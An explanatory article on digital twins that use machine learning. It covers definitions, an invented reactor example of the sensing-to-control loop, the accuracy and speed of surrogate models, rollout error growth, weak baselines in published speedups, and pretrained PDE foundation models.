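# Digital twins with embedded AI: prediction, control and safety oversight

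## What is a digital twin, and what does AI do inside it?

A digital twin is a computational model of one particular physical system, such as a certain jet engine, wind farm or patient. Data from the system keep the model current, and the model forecasts what the system will do. People or machines use the forecasts to decide how to act. A twin of a jet engine describes one engine on one aircraft, including its wear from service, while an ordinary simulation describes that type of engine in general.

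Digital twins increasingly use machine learning, in which a program fits its behaviour to data instead of following rules that a person wrote. It turns raw sensor signals into usable estimates, replaces simulations that run too slowly, and in some systems chooses which action to take. When a learned component's output is used to control a valve or a rudder, errors in that output also affect how the valve or rudder moves.

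### Definition and origins

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a consensus report by an expert committee, defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that reproduces how a system is built, the setting it operates in and how it behaves. The system can be natural, engineered or social. Data from the physical counterpart must dynamically update the twin, which must also have "a predictive capability" and inform "decisions that realize value". The committee takes "predictive capability" to mean forecasting beyond the available data, and it treats the two-way interaction between virtual and physical as central to the concept. It adapted an aerospace definition by widening "asset" to cover things like organs and cities, adding the requirement for prediction, and making the two-way interaction explicit.

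The idea of a digital twin is older than the name. Michael Grieves worked on product lifecycle management (PLM), the practice of keeping all the information about a product together from design to disposal. Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, dates his first presentation of the idea to October 2002. Grieves and Vickers (2017), in *Digital Twin*, reproduce a December 2002 slide titled "Conceptual Ideal for PLM". It shows a real space, a virtual space, a link that carries data from the real to the virtual and another that carries information back. Grieves called this the Mirrored Spaces Model and then the Information Mirroring Model, before he adopted "digital twin", the name John Vickers of NASA had coined.

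The report's second chapter, *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), traces the term to NASA technology roadmaps from around 2010. NASA meant an "ultra-realistic" simulation of a single spacecraft or aircraft, built from the best physical models, sensor updates and the history of the fleet. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, trace the idea further back, to the simulators of the Apollo programme. Other fields have long used a similar loop between a model and the real system. Weather forecasters correct their numerical models with fresh observations, and control engineers use model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short plan against a model, applies the first step and plans again.

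The return link proved difficult to build. Twelve years after the slide, Grieves conceded in *Digital Twin White Paper* (2014) that the two-way connection "has been lagging behind". Even the more advanced manufacturers simulated production, handed the resulting plans to the factory and then stopped using the virtual models.

### Model, shadow and twin

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) reviewed the manufacturing literature and classified it by which way data flow automatically between a physical system and its digital counterpart. With a digital model, an engineer manually enters the measurements and makes any changes the results suggest. A digital shadow automatically receives data from the physical system but does not automatically send any back. Under this scheme, a digital twin has automatic flow in both directions, so a change on either side produces a change on the other. They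 found little literature on digital twins in this sense.

Researchers disagree about whether a digital twin has to act on the physical system. Zech and David include closed-loop control in the concept and call a system without it a "mere" digital shadow. The National Academies also require two-way interaction, but they allow a person to act on the twin's output. One of their examples is a cancer patient's twin that takes in new data after each scan and helps plan treatment. The Academies call this a twin, but under Kritzinger's scheme it is a shadow if no command passes automatically from the computer to the patient. Grieves and Vickers use a still broader definition that covers a "potential or actual" product, so a twin can represent something that hasn't been built yet. Even a single paper can use more than one definition. In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification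 for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) adopt the Academies' definition and, a few lines later, Kritzinger's test of automatic flow.

The strict reading is useful because it keeps vendors from selling just any live dashboard as a twin. The broad reading is probably more useful for safety questions, because an operator who follows a wrong forecast can do the same damage as a controller that follows it. But a report that uses the broad reading has to state separately who or what carries the decision back to the physical system.

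Whichever definition of a digital twin one uses, few published studies demonstrate a working return path from the virtual side to the physical side. Chen and colleagues put the share below 10%, citing a review by Kreuzer and co-authors. Kreuzer and colleagues examined 149 studies of twins with integrated AI, but in their abstract they say only that a majority show no such connection. They also report that many studies concentrate on the AI and do little to model the twin itself, and that only a small portion use real-time data from a physical system. Much of this literature would therefore not qualify even as work on digital shadows. The 10% figure counts publications, so it is little guide to how many plants run closed loops that nobody has written up.

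Willcox and Segundo, who chaired and directed the Academies' study, write in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of success. The published figures give this view some support. Zech and David repeat General Electric's report of 10–20% lower maintenance costs and 20% less unplanned downtime, but the company was reporting on its own products, and the figures refer to digital technologies in general rather than digital twins specifically.

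### An invented reactor

A hypothetical chemical reactor, with invented numbers, illustrates the parts of a twin. The reactor gives off heat, which a flow of coolant carries away. Its normal temperature is 80 °C, and operators must keep it below an operating limit of 92 °C. At 95 °C, an independent trip shuts the reaction down. The trip is a safety instrumented system, meaning that it has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it takes no input from the twin.

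Let x be the number of degrees above 80, and let u be the extra coolant flow, in percentage points above the normal flow. Each minute the real reactor follows

x(next) = 1.05x − 0.5u

With normal cooling (u = 0), a reactor at exactly 80 °C stays there, but any excess above that grows by 5% a minute because a hotter reaction runs faster and releases more heat. Each extra percentage point of coolant lowers the next minute's temperature by half a degree. The operating limit is x = 12 and the trip is x = 15.

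The twin does not contain this equation. It contains a surrogate, a fast approximation that a learning algorithm has fitted to data:

x(next) = 1.02x − 0.5u

The surrogate models the coolant's effect exactly but underestimates how fast the reactor heats itself, so its forecast for the next minute is too low by 0.03x, regardless of the coolant. The error is 0.12 °C at 84 °C and 0.36 °C at the operating limit.

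### Once round the loop

The loop begins with sensing. The invented reactor needs one thermometer, but real twins may draw on cameras, vibration sensors, inspection records and operating logs. Zech and David describe a two-storey test building with sensors in its walls that report air temperature, humidity and the moisture of the wall. Machine learning can turn an image or a vibration trace into a number, such as a degree of wear, and can flag readings that do not fit the usual pattern. It can also help choose which data to collect next. However, a faulty reading and a rare but real event may look alike. Willcox and Segundo ask for methods that discard faulty readings but keep rare events, and they warn that learning methods tuned for average performance may make large errors on rare events.

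The next step is state estimation, which combines a forecast with noisy measurements to infer the system's present condition. Suppose the twin forecast a minute ago that the temperature would now be 83.8 °C, and the thermometer reads 84.2 °C. An estimator that weights both equally gives 84.0 °C, so x = 4. In a real plant, the most important quantities may have no sensor, so the estimator infers them from quantities that do. Learned models help when the data arrive late, incomplete or in several forms. Engineers use the term "virtual sensing" when a model supplies a value that no instrument measures.

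The twin uses the estimated state to predict the result of each available action. The surrogate forecasts 84.08 °C in one minute with no extra coolant, 82.08 °C with 4 extra points, and 80.08 °C with 8. This toy surrogate is a single line of arithmetic, but engineers usually use surrogates for speed. Zech and David cite the twin of a port structure, for which engineers first ran a detailed physics simulation under many loads and then trained a neural network on the results. The network predicts the behaviour of the whole structure from sensor data in real time, which the physics simulation alone could not do.

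The controller then uses the prediction to choose an action. Suppose the reactor's controller weighs the excess temperature against a penalty for moving the coolant sharply, and picks 4 points. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting from a prediction to an action. A twin can search for the best action each time, as MPC does. It can apply a policy, which is a rule that maps the estimated state to an action, or it can reason from explicit knowledge, such as an expert's rule that high temperature calls for a fast fan. Machine learning can speed up the search, for example by supplying a good first guess, or replace it with a neural network that serves as the policy. One way to train such a network is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher.

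Machine learning has the smallest role in actuation, the step that moves the coolant valve. An automatic controller or a person carries out the decision. The main concern is whether the command that arrives is the one the twin issued, and Willcox and Segundo call it paramount to secure these messages against interference.

A minute later the reactor is at 82.20 °C, 0.12 °C above the surrogate's forecast of 82.08 °C. The gap suggests that the factor 1.02 is too low, but the evidence is weak because the thermometer and the estimate had differed by 0.2 °C a minute earlier. The last stage, model update, determines how much to adjust the model in response to such gaps. Adjusting for every gap would fit the model to noise, but ignoring them all would leave its errors uncorrected. Online learning methods can adjust a model continuously as data arrive, which matters because the physical system changes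 as parts wear and operators alter how they run it. Each update also changes the model that engineers tested, so the National Academies hold that a twin may need continual validation.

How fast all this must happen depends on the system. Chen and colleagues define real time as fast enough to predict and control the system without interruption, which for the invented reactor means well under a minute. A twin that schedules engine maintenance can wait until the aircraft has landed. Grieves similarly says that the twin and the system need to synchronise only often enough for each use to have current information.

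### Offline and online use

Much of the AI in a twin is trained away from the running plant. Chen and colleagues call functions offline when they run outside the system's operation, such as design studies, model training and calibration. Online functions use current data to update the twin or support decisions while the system runs.

The two are often combined in one component. Chen and colleagues describe an uncrewed aircraft whose twin uses strain measurements to estimate the health of the structure. Its developers worked out a policy offline, before the flight. In flight, the policy only has to look up the estimated health and choose a harder 3g manoeuvre or a gentler 2g one. The heavy computation happens on the ground, where there is more time and a failed trial doesn't damage anything.

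A simulator used for offline training leaves out friction, sensor delay, noise and rare events, and a system trained on it can learn to rely on their absence. This mismatch is usually called the sim-to-real gap, and Liu and David (2026) point out in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that it propagates from the simulator into the AI. One remedy is to vary the simulator on purpose. They cite an OpenAI project that trained a robotic hand in simulation while changing the size, mass and friction of the objects it handled, after which the learned skill carried over to the physical hand. A reactor policy trained only against the surrogate would learn to control a plant that heats itself by 2% a minute, and would then have to control one that heats itself by 5%.

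### Advisory, supervisory and direct control

Online twins differ in how much authority they have over the equipment. Under advisory control, the AI recommends an action, such as "raise coolant by 4 points", and an operator decides whether to take it. Under supervisory control, the AI changes setpoints, which are the target values for lower-level controllers. The twin might lower the reactor's temperature target from 80 °C to 79 °C while an ordinary controller adjusts the valve. Under direct control, the AI commands the actuator itself, for example by sending the valve its position every minute.

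These degrees do not correspond to the distinction between shadow and twin. An advisory system with automatic data input is a shadow in Kritzinger's scheme but can be a full twin in the Academies'. Supervisory and direct control both satisfy the strict definition, but they differ in what protects the plant from a bad prediction. Under supervisory control, the lower-level controller can have its own limits on how far and how fast it moves the valve, and it keeps holding the last target if the twin stops sending new ones. With direct control, engineers have to provide that protection separately.

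Mixed arrangements are common enough that the National Academies describe decisions "shared jointly" by a twin and a person working as a team. A plant might let the twin move the coolant by up to 2 points without approval and require an operator's consent for anything larger. The surrogate's error is the same 0.12 °C at 84 °C in all these arrangements, but they differ in who or what has a chance to catch it before the temperature reaches 95 °C and triggers the trip.

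## How does a learned surrogate predict what the physical system will do?

A controller that compares possible actions needs a forecast for each one. If the invented reactor's controller chooses among three coolant flows (0, 4 or 8 extra points) every minute, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-minute plans. A good optimiser tests only a small fraction of them, but it may still need hundreds of forecasts before the next minute begins.

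A high-fidelity model usually runs too slowly to keep up with the physical system. It divides the system into small cells and solves partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as temperature and pressure vary in space and time. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, simulated the air flow around cars with OpenFOAM, a widely used industrial package. Their reference runs had about 22 million cells and took on average 6,444 seconds (1 hour 47 minutes) on 256 processor cores. Starting from 84 °C with no extra coolant, the reactor would reach its 95 °C trip in the 28th minute. If one simulation of the reactor took as long as those runs, the forecast would be ready more than an hour after the trip.

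A coarser simulation is faster but less accurate. The car simulation took 547 seconds on four cores with about 441,000 cells, and its surface pressures differed from the reference by 26% on average. A surrogate does most of the computing in advance, so each live forecast takes a fraction of a second. *Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) lists three routes to a model fast enough for a live twin: a simplified physical model with learned terms for what it leaves out, a black-box model fitted to data, and a reduced version of a detailed simulation.

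### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes a forecast by comparing the present situation with recorded ones. The engineer chooses a kernel k, which is a formula for how similar two inputs are. The forecast for a new input x* is then

m(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

Here y lists the recorded outcomes, K holds the similarity of every pair of recorded inputs, k* holds the similarity of the new input to each recorded one, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The result is a weighted sum of past outcomes. A second formula gives the variance of the forecast, which is small near the recorded inputs and grows with distance from them:

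v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

This built-in error estimate is the main attraction of the method, although it is only as good as the chosen kernel. A few dozen or a few hundred records can be enough when the system has few inputs. Large data sets are a problem because the computation needed to invert K grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data requires eight times the computation.

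Far from its data, a Gaussian process reverts to the engineer's initial assumptions. Suppose the only record from the reactor shows the temperature rising from 84 °C to 84.2 °C in one minute with no extra coolant. The engineer assumes a default forecast of 80 °C and a kernel of exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference in degrees. At 92 °C, the similarity to the one record is exp(−8), or about 0.0003, so the model forecasts 80.00 °C for the next minute, while the real reactor would be at 92.60 °C. But the variance would be almost back at its starting value, so the operator could see that the data had contributed almost nothing to this forecast.

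### Reduced-order models built by projection

Projection keeps the equations of the detailed model but solves them for far fewer unknowns. Engineers first run the detailed simulation under many conditions and store the results as snapshots. A standard technique called proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) then finds the small set of patterns whose combinations best reproduce the snapshots.

Suppose a detailed model of the reactor vessel tracked 10,000 temperatures in a list z, with z(next) = Az + Bu. If the columns of V are 30 POD patterns, then z ≈ Vc, where c holds just 30 coefficients, and the reduced model is

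c(next) = (VᵀAV)c + (VᵀB)u

The matrix VᵀAV has 900 entries, while A has up to 100 million, and engineers can compute the smaller matrix once, offline. Because the surrogate keeps the physical equations in reduced form, mathematicians can in favourable cases calculate a guaranteed bound on the error of each forecast. However, engineers need both the snapshots and access to the solver's equations to build the surrogate.

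The method works poorly when a few fixed patterns can't describe the solutions, as with a sharp front that moves through the vessel. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*. Their test case was Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through porous material, with permeability that changes abruptly from place to place. Even the best combination of 30 POD patterns left an error of 2.1%, against 0.44–0.78% for a Fourier neural operator, a type of neural network described below. Matching the network's accuracy took 125 to 335 patterns. The reduced model also had to reassemble the full set of equations for each new material, which limited its speedup to about 20 times. Huang and colleagues call this an unfavourable case for projection and still recommend projection for problems that depend smoothly on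 a few parameters.

### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the solution of an equation as a neural network that takes a position and a time and returns, for example, a temperature. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss with three parts. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, writes it as a sum of squares:

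L(θ) = ‖equation residual‖² + ‖boundary mismatch‖² + ‖sensor mismatch‖²

The equation residual measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the PDE at chosen points. The boundary term does the same for conditions at the walls and the start, and the sensor term compares the output with measurements. A PINN therefore needs the governing equation but no library of solved examples, which makes it appealing when measurements are sparse.

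A small loss does not guarantee an accurate solution. In continuous time, the uncooled reactor obeys dx/dt = 0.0488x, and both the correct curve and x = 0 satisfy this equation. A network could start at x = 4 as required, drop to zero between two of the chosen points and stay there. Its residual would be zero at every later point, even though the real reactor would be heating up towards its trip.

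Neural networks also learn smooth features much sooner than fine ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Duraisamy trained a small network on the sum of four sine waves of equal height. The fastest wave, with 15 cycles, took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the slowest, with one cycle. In a reactor vessel, a fine feature could be a narrow hot spot. Spectral bias affects the other neural surrogates too, but it is a particular problem for PINNs because the derivatives in the PDE magnify fine-scale errors.

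PINNs have a more basic drawback inside a control loop. A standard PINN solves for one starting state and one coolant plan, so engineers have to retrain it for each new candidate plan. They can make the plan an input to the network, but then the network has to learn a family of solutions.

### Neural operators

Neural operators learn from solved examples to map an entire input function, such as the current temperature field or a coolant schedule, to an entire output field. The two best-known designs are DeepONet and the Fourier neural operator (FNO).

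DeepONet uses two networks. One reads the input function f and returns p coefficients bₖ, and the other reads a position y and returns the values of p learned patterns tₖ. The forecast at y is

G(f)(y) ≈ b₁(f)t₁(y) + b₂(f)t₂(y) + … + bₚ(f)tₚ(y)

DeepONet's output is again a sum of fixed patterns, so it has the same weakness as projection when features move. Huang and colleagues cite tests on two standard problems. In the first, a flow carries a shape along unchanged. In the second, the inviscid Burgers equation, a wave steepens into a shock. DeepONet's error was 7.95% on the first and 28.5% on the second, compared with 0.71% and 1.57% for the FNO.

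An FNO passes the field through several layers. Each layer has the basic form

h(next) = σ(Wh + F⁻¹(R · Fh))

The Fourier transform F splits the field h into waves of different lengths. The layer discards the shorter waves, the learned weights R rescale and mix the channels of the longest ones, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. W is a learned matrix that acts at each point separately, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The long waves carry information across the whole domain in one layer, but discarding the shorter ones limits the fine detail the Fourier part can carry.

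Neural operators need many solved examples, which usually come from the slow solver they are meant to replace. On Darcy flow, Huang and Stuart's version of the FNO had an error of 0.92% after training on 1,000 examples and 0.49% after 8,000. The error fell roughly as N^(−0.30), where N is the number of examples, so halving it takes about ten times as many. Larger networks hardly helped once the error was near 0.5%, whereas a finer grid could keep reducing the conventional solver's error.

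A surrogate trained on a solver also learns the solver's errors. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) examines how neural surrogates treat waves of different lengths and finds that they reproduce the characteristic errors of the numerical scheme that generated their training data. If the test data come from the same scheme, a surrogate that copies these errors can score as well as or better than one that has learned the true physics. A good score against the simulator therefore doesn't show how well a twin's surrogate matches the plant.

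### Learning only the error of a physics model

A hybrid model keeps a physical model f and trains a correction δ on the gap between its forecasts and the measurements:

x(next) = f(x, u) + δ(x, u)

In the invented reactor, the existing surrogate, 1.02x − 0.5u, could serve as f. The correct δ is then 0.03x, which is much simpler to learn than the reactor's whole behaviour. But distinguishing the 0.12 °C gap at 84 °C from measurement noise takes a lot of data. If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, averaging about 100 independent readings near that temperature reduces the uncertainty of the average to 0.02 °C.

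Schena and colleagues take a related approach, in which the physical equations stay fixed and training adjusts only the uncertain terms inside them. They tested it on simplified simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a tank of cryogenic fluid, and the models fitted their data within a few iterations. The researchers already knew the missing terms in all three simulations, so the real machines would probably be harder to model.

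A one-step test can miss failures in a learned correction. Huang and colleagues warn that a correction may reduce the average error and still make a long simulation drift or become unstable. The best-supported remedy is to train the correction inside the running solver, so that it trains on the states its own earlier corrections produce.

Other hybrids divide the work by scale. In a method called HINTS, a DeepONet removes the smooth part of the error and a classical iterative solver removes the fine part, which is what each does well. Huang and colleagues report that the combination reaches machine precision on problems where either component alone stalls or diverges. However, it is slower than a single pass through a network because it iterates until the equations balance.

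### How errors grow in a rollout

Most surrogates of changing systems predict one short step. To look further ahead, the twin feeds each forecast back in as the next input, which is called a rollout. Starting at 84 °C with no extra coolant, the reactor and its surrogate separate as follows:

| Minutes ahead | Reactor (°C) | Surrogate (°C) | Gap (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.20 | 84.08 | 0.12 |
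| 5 | 85.11 | 84.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 86.52 | 84.88 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 90.61 | 85.94 | 4.67 |

Ten errors of 0.12 °C would account for only 1.20 °C of the 1.64 °C gap at ten minutes. Another 0.31 °C arises because the surrogate's one-step error is 0.03x and x is rising. The remaining 0.13 °C arises because the surrogate multiplies its earlier errors by 1.02 each minute. The consequences for an operator are larger than this gap suggests, because the reactor passes its 92 °C operating limit in the 23rd minute, but the surrogate predicts that this will happen in the 56th.

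More generally, suppose each one-step forecast is wrong by at most ε, and the surrogate multiplies any difference between two starting states by at most L. The error after n steps is then at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

This sum never exceeds ε/(1 − L) if L is below 1, but it grows exponentially if L is above 1. Increasing the coolant by 0.2 points for each degree of excess temperature changes the reactor's factor from 1.05 to 0.95 and the surrogate's from 1.02 to 0.92. The first forecast is still 0.12 °C too low, but the gap peaks at 0.71 °C after 15 minutes and then shrinks. A surrogate that is adequate for a system that damps disturbances can therefore be poor for one that amplifies them.

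Huang and Stuart measured how rollout error grows on a turbulent two-dimensional flow. They trained Fourier neural operators (FNOs) on 200 simulated trajectories and applied them 30 times in a row. The error averaged around 1% over the 30 steps. It grew roughly linearly at first and much faster later, possibly because the predicted flows no longer resembled those in the training data. Training the networks on two or three consecutive steps, with their own forecasts as inputs, reduced the error but did not stop it from growing.

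Building physical rules into the network also helps. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) tests networks on the shallow-water equations, which describe waves in a thin layer of fluid. The best network combined physical constraints with symmetry, so that rotating or mirroring the input does the same to the forecast. Over 50-hour rollouts from 20 starting states, it was more accurate than other networks of similar size.

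In chaotic systems, even a perfect model's predictions eventually diverge from the real system, because tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Duraisamy points out that a surrogate can still reproduce a chaotic system's long-run statistics, such as its average flow, even when it cannot predict what the system will do next. Those statistics may be enough to design a wing, but selecting a controller's next action requires predicting the trajectory.

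### How much faster are surrogates?

Published speedups depend heavily on which conventional solver researchers choose for comparison. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method for solving fluid-related PDEs. In 76 of these articles, researchers claimed to beat the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

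McGreivy and Hakim required a fair comparison to be made at equal accuracy or equal runtime and to use an efficient conventional method. Researchers often break the equal-accuracy rule by timing a surrogate against the highly precise solver that produced its training data, even though that solver would also run faster on a coarser grid. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the conventional method outperformed the surrogate in seven. The thousandfold speedup in the original Fourier neural operator (FNO) paper shrank to sevenfold, and another paper's 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown.

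Researchers also underreport failures. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. The review's search ended in April 2023, and the review excluded reduced-order models, Darcy flow and weather. It also excluded PINNs, on the grounds that standard methods were already known to beat them at solving PDEs. The 79% figure is therefore not an estimate for surrogates in general.

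Later researchers have mostly built on this critique, but not always consistently. Huang and colleagues cite McGreivy and Hakim's count, yet they rank learned corrections and learned discretisations as the hybrids with the strongest evidence. They base this on two well-known papers that McGreivy and Hakim had marked as using weak baselines. One paper reported a method up to 80 times faster than its baseline, but the method was slightly slower than a stronger baseline. The other paper's method was still faster than a stronger baseline, but by only about half as much as first reported. The ranking may still be right about reliability, since these hybrids keep most of a conventional solver, but the evidence for their speed is weaker than the ranking suggests.

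Huang and Stuart offer some of the most careful recent measurements. They matched one family of neural operators against a suitable conventional solver on three problems and left out the cost of training, which favours the networks:

| Problem | Conventional baseline | Error of the neural operator | Speed of the neural operator at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | Finite elements with multigrid, on one CPU core | 0.5–10% | Slightly faster on a CPU, and about ten times faster again on a GPU |
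| Two-dimensional turbulent flow | Pseudospectral solver, on one CPU core or one GPU | About 1% over 30 steps | About ten times faster on either |
| Air flow around cars | OpenFOAM, on 4 to 256 CPU cores | 12.0–13.5% | Faster, partly because it predicts only the surface pressure |

The GPU result for Darcy flow compares a GPU with a single CPU core, so part of the gain comes from the hardware. In all three problems, the networks lost their advantage as the required accuracy rose.

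Learned surrogates do less well on other problems. *Are Fourier Neural Operators Really Faster for Time-Domain Wave Propagation?* (2025) compares an FNO variant with a classical solver for seismic waves on the same 10-metre grid. The network took from 1.4 to more than 80 times as long. An earlier claim of a ten-million-fold speedup for such waves came from comparing a network on one GPU with a conventional code on a cluster of CPUs.

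A surrogate's speed advantage can be much larger when it runs many forecasts at once. *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) compares the speed of a surrogate for fluid heated from below with that of Oceananigans, a highly optimised solver. The two took similar times to forecast a single trajectory, but the surrogate was far faster on large batches. A controller that compares hundreds of coolant plans from the same starting state runs this kind of batch.

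Training costs can also cancel a speedup. Huang and colleagues calculate how many forecasts a surrogate must make before it saves any computing:

N* = (γN + τ) / (1 − 1/S)

N is the number of training examples, γ is the computing time needed to produce each one, τ is the computing time needed for training, and S is the speedup per forecast. Both γ and τ are measured in units of one conventional solve. In one application from the original FNO paper, each forecast took 0.005 seconds instead of 2.2, a 440-fold speedup. But producing the data and training the network took about 12 hours, and the task needed only 30,000 forecasts. In total, the task took about 12 hours with the network and just over 18 with the conventional solver, so the network was about 1.5 times faster overall. This calculation uses the paper's original solver, and a faster one would reduce the gain further.

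Break-even matters less for a twin that runs for months. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Darcy flow, a network trained on 1,000 examples broke even after about 30,000 forecasts on a coarse grid and 900,000 on a fine one. A controller that makes 1,000 forecasts a minute would reach those totals in half an hour and 15 hours, respectively. The controller also needs each forecast by a deadline, and a surrogate that meets it can be worth having even if it never saves as much computation as its training used. The weak-baseline problem still applies, because a coarser conventional solver or a projection model might meet the same deadline with errors that engineers understand better.

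### Accuracy outside the training range

The National Academies note that a physical system may enter states far from those the model's developers considered when they first verified it. Operating records rarely cover such states. A well-run reactor spends nearly all its time close to 80 °C, so its records contain little data from near 92 °C, where a wrong forecast would matter most.

Huang and colleagues compared the results of several benchmark suites and found that surrogates consistently do better on new cases drawn from the training conditions than on cases with different boundaries, shapes or grid resolutions. Dense training data can hide this difference, because interpolating between known cases looks like a general ability to predict. The results are less useful for estimating how much worse a surrogate would do at a particular plant. None of the suites combines strong conventional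 solvers, reduced-order models and tests under changed conditions. Which network does better also varies between suites. The FNO beat U-Net, a rival design, on all 11 tasks in one suite, on 43% of tasks in a second and on 20% in a third.

A surrogate can have a very low test error without having learned the underlying physics. Huang and colleagues rebuilt a network designed to learn a problem's Green's function, which describes how a disturbance at one point affects every other point. Its test error was about one part in ten million, but the Green's function it had learned was wrong because it lacked the required symmetry and violated the boundary conditions. There is no physical reason to expect such a network to be accurate on cases unlike those it was trained on.

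A surrogate can make large errors even near the edge of its training data. In Huang and Stuart's car tests, the worst forecast was for a relatively tall vehicle with strong pressure changes over its bonnet, although it came from the same collection of designs as the training examples. The network predicted only surface pressure, so the researchers had no full flow field to check against the governing equations. Huang and Stuart conclude that reliable use will need uncertainty estimates, warnings for unfamiliar inputs, and a conventional solver ready to take over.

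Weather forecasting is the best-known success for neural surrogates, but Duraisamy argues that it is an unusually favourable case. The training data smooth the atmosphere to a resolution of about 25 km, and the usual scores give more weight to large-scale patterns than to fine detail. The initial error doubles only three to five times over a ten-day forecast. The networks also learn from a huge, well-organised record of the system they predict, and few factories have comparable data. Pretraining on many other physical systems is one attempt to make up for scarce data.

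Testing a surrogate only inside its training range can be misleading. In the invented reactor, at 84 °C with no extra coolant, the one-record Gaussian process forecasts the next minute's temperature exactly, and the linear surrogate's forecast is 0.12 °C too low. An engineer who tested only there would choose the Gaussian process. At 92 °C, outside that range, the Gaussian process is 12.6 °C too low and the linear surrogate is 0.36 °C too low.

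## What do foundation models and language-model agents add?

The surrogate in the invented reactor learned only from that reactor's records, which contain little data near the 92 °C operating limit. A foundation model might make up for part of this shortage because its developers pretrain it on broad data, often from many other systems, and then adapt it to particular tasks.

The term "foundation model" covers two different components of a digital twin. A pretrained physical predictor forecasts temperatures, flows or sensor readings, so it can replace the surrogate model. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), trained mainly on text, chooses which software tools to call and what inputs to send them. An agent can query the twin, set up a simulation or suggest a setpoint, but the forecasts still come from the twin. Good results with a physical predictor are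 therefore little evidence that an agent will work, and vice versa.

### Pretraining on many equations

A neural operator usually learns one family of problems, but Poseidon, a network for two-dimensional physics that Maximilian Herde and co-authors presented in 2024, learns from several. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) puts its pretraining data at about 80,000 simulated flows of liquids and gases. Each snapshot gives the density, the pressure and two components of velocity on a 128 × 128 grid. The network learns to predict a later snapshot from an earlier one and the time interval between them. It trains on every such pair in a simulation, so 11 snapshots supply 55 examples instead of the 10 from consecutive pairs.

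*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (Medvedev, Armbruster and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers adapt such a network to a new system. They keep the pretrained weights in its core but replace the layers that read the input and write the output, because a new system rarely has the same four variables. For the reactor, the new layers would handle a temperature field and a coolant flow. The engineers then train all the weights on data from the new system, using smaller steps for the core so that it keeps most of what it learned.

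Medvedev and colleagues also tried adding the governing equation to this training. They tested it on the Poisson equation, which can describe the steady temperature around a set of heat sources. With one solved example and a penalty for violating the equation, Poseidon reached an accuracy that otherwise took at least 32 solved examples. The training also included unsolved problems with many more source shapes, which took almost no effort to generate. With 2,048 solved examples, training on data alone gave the lowest error, but the solutions satisfied the equation less well. Like a PINN, this method needs the governing equation, and in a real reactor the reaction rate may be the part that engineers know least.

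### How much does pretraining help?

The most encouraging test for digital twins forecasts weather on Mars, where records are short. In *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere*, Schmude, Roy and colleagues (2026) added layers to the pretrained model Poseidon to connect different heights in the atmosphere. They then trained it on 34 GB of data from four Martian years, which typically took 13 hours on one GPU. On a held-out year, its error was 34.4% lower than that of the same network trained from random starting weights. With 95% of the atmospheric columns hidden from the input, the error was still 33.8% lower. Doubling the training time didn't help the randomly initialised network, which began to overfit.

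The gains were smaller when the physics differed more from the pretraining data. Rautela and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested small versions of Poseidon and a similar model, MORPH, on shock waves in layered materials and on cracks in tungsten. Both models were pretrained mostly on fluids. Pretraining reduced the error by at most a factor of about two, and the advantage shrank as the researchers added training data. On the cracks, the pretrained MORPH did worse than a MORPH trained from scratch. On the shock waves, MORPH trained from scratch also beat the pretrained Poseidon at every data size, but Poseidon was probably at a disadvantage because the researchers had to shrink the images to fit its grid.

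Larger models still need comparisons of this kind. Walrus, a physics foundation model from 2025, has 1.2 billion parameters. In *Small Models, Strong Priors*, Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026) compared it with specialist networks of up to 9.5 million parameters, each trained on one of eight benchmarks. Walrus had the best average rank for one-step forecasts, at 1.44, followed by the larger specialists at 1.94. The specialists had about a sixth of Walrus's error on an acoustic problem, but they fell further behind in long rollouts, particularly on chaotic flows.

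Sankaran and colleagues also trained a single 10-million-parameter network on all eight benchmarks. Its error was higher than the specialists' on every benchmark, by up to 19 times. They suggest the network may have been too small to learn so many kinds of physics. They also point out that the developers of many foundation models never train the same network on a single task, so nobody can tell how much of the performance comes from pretraining.

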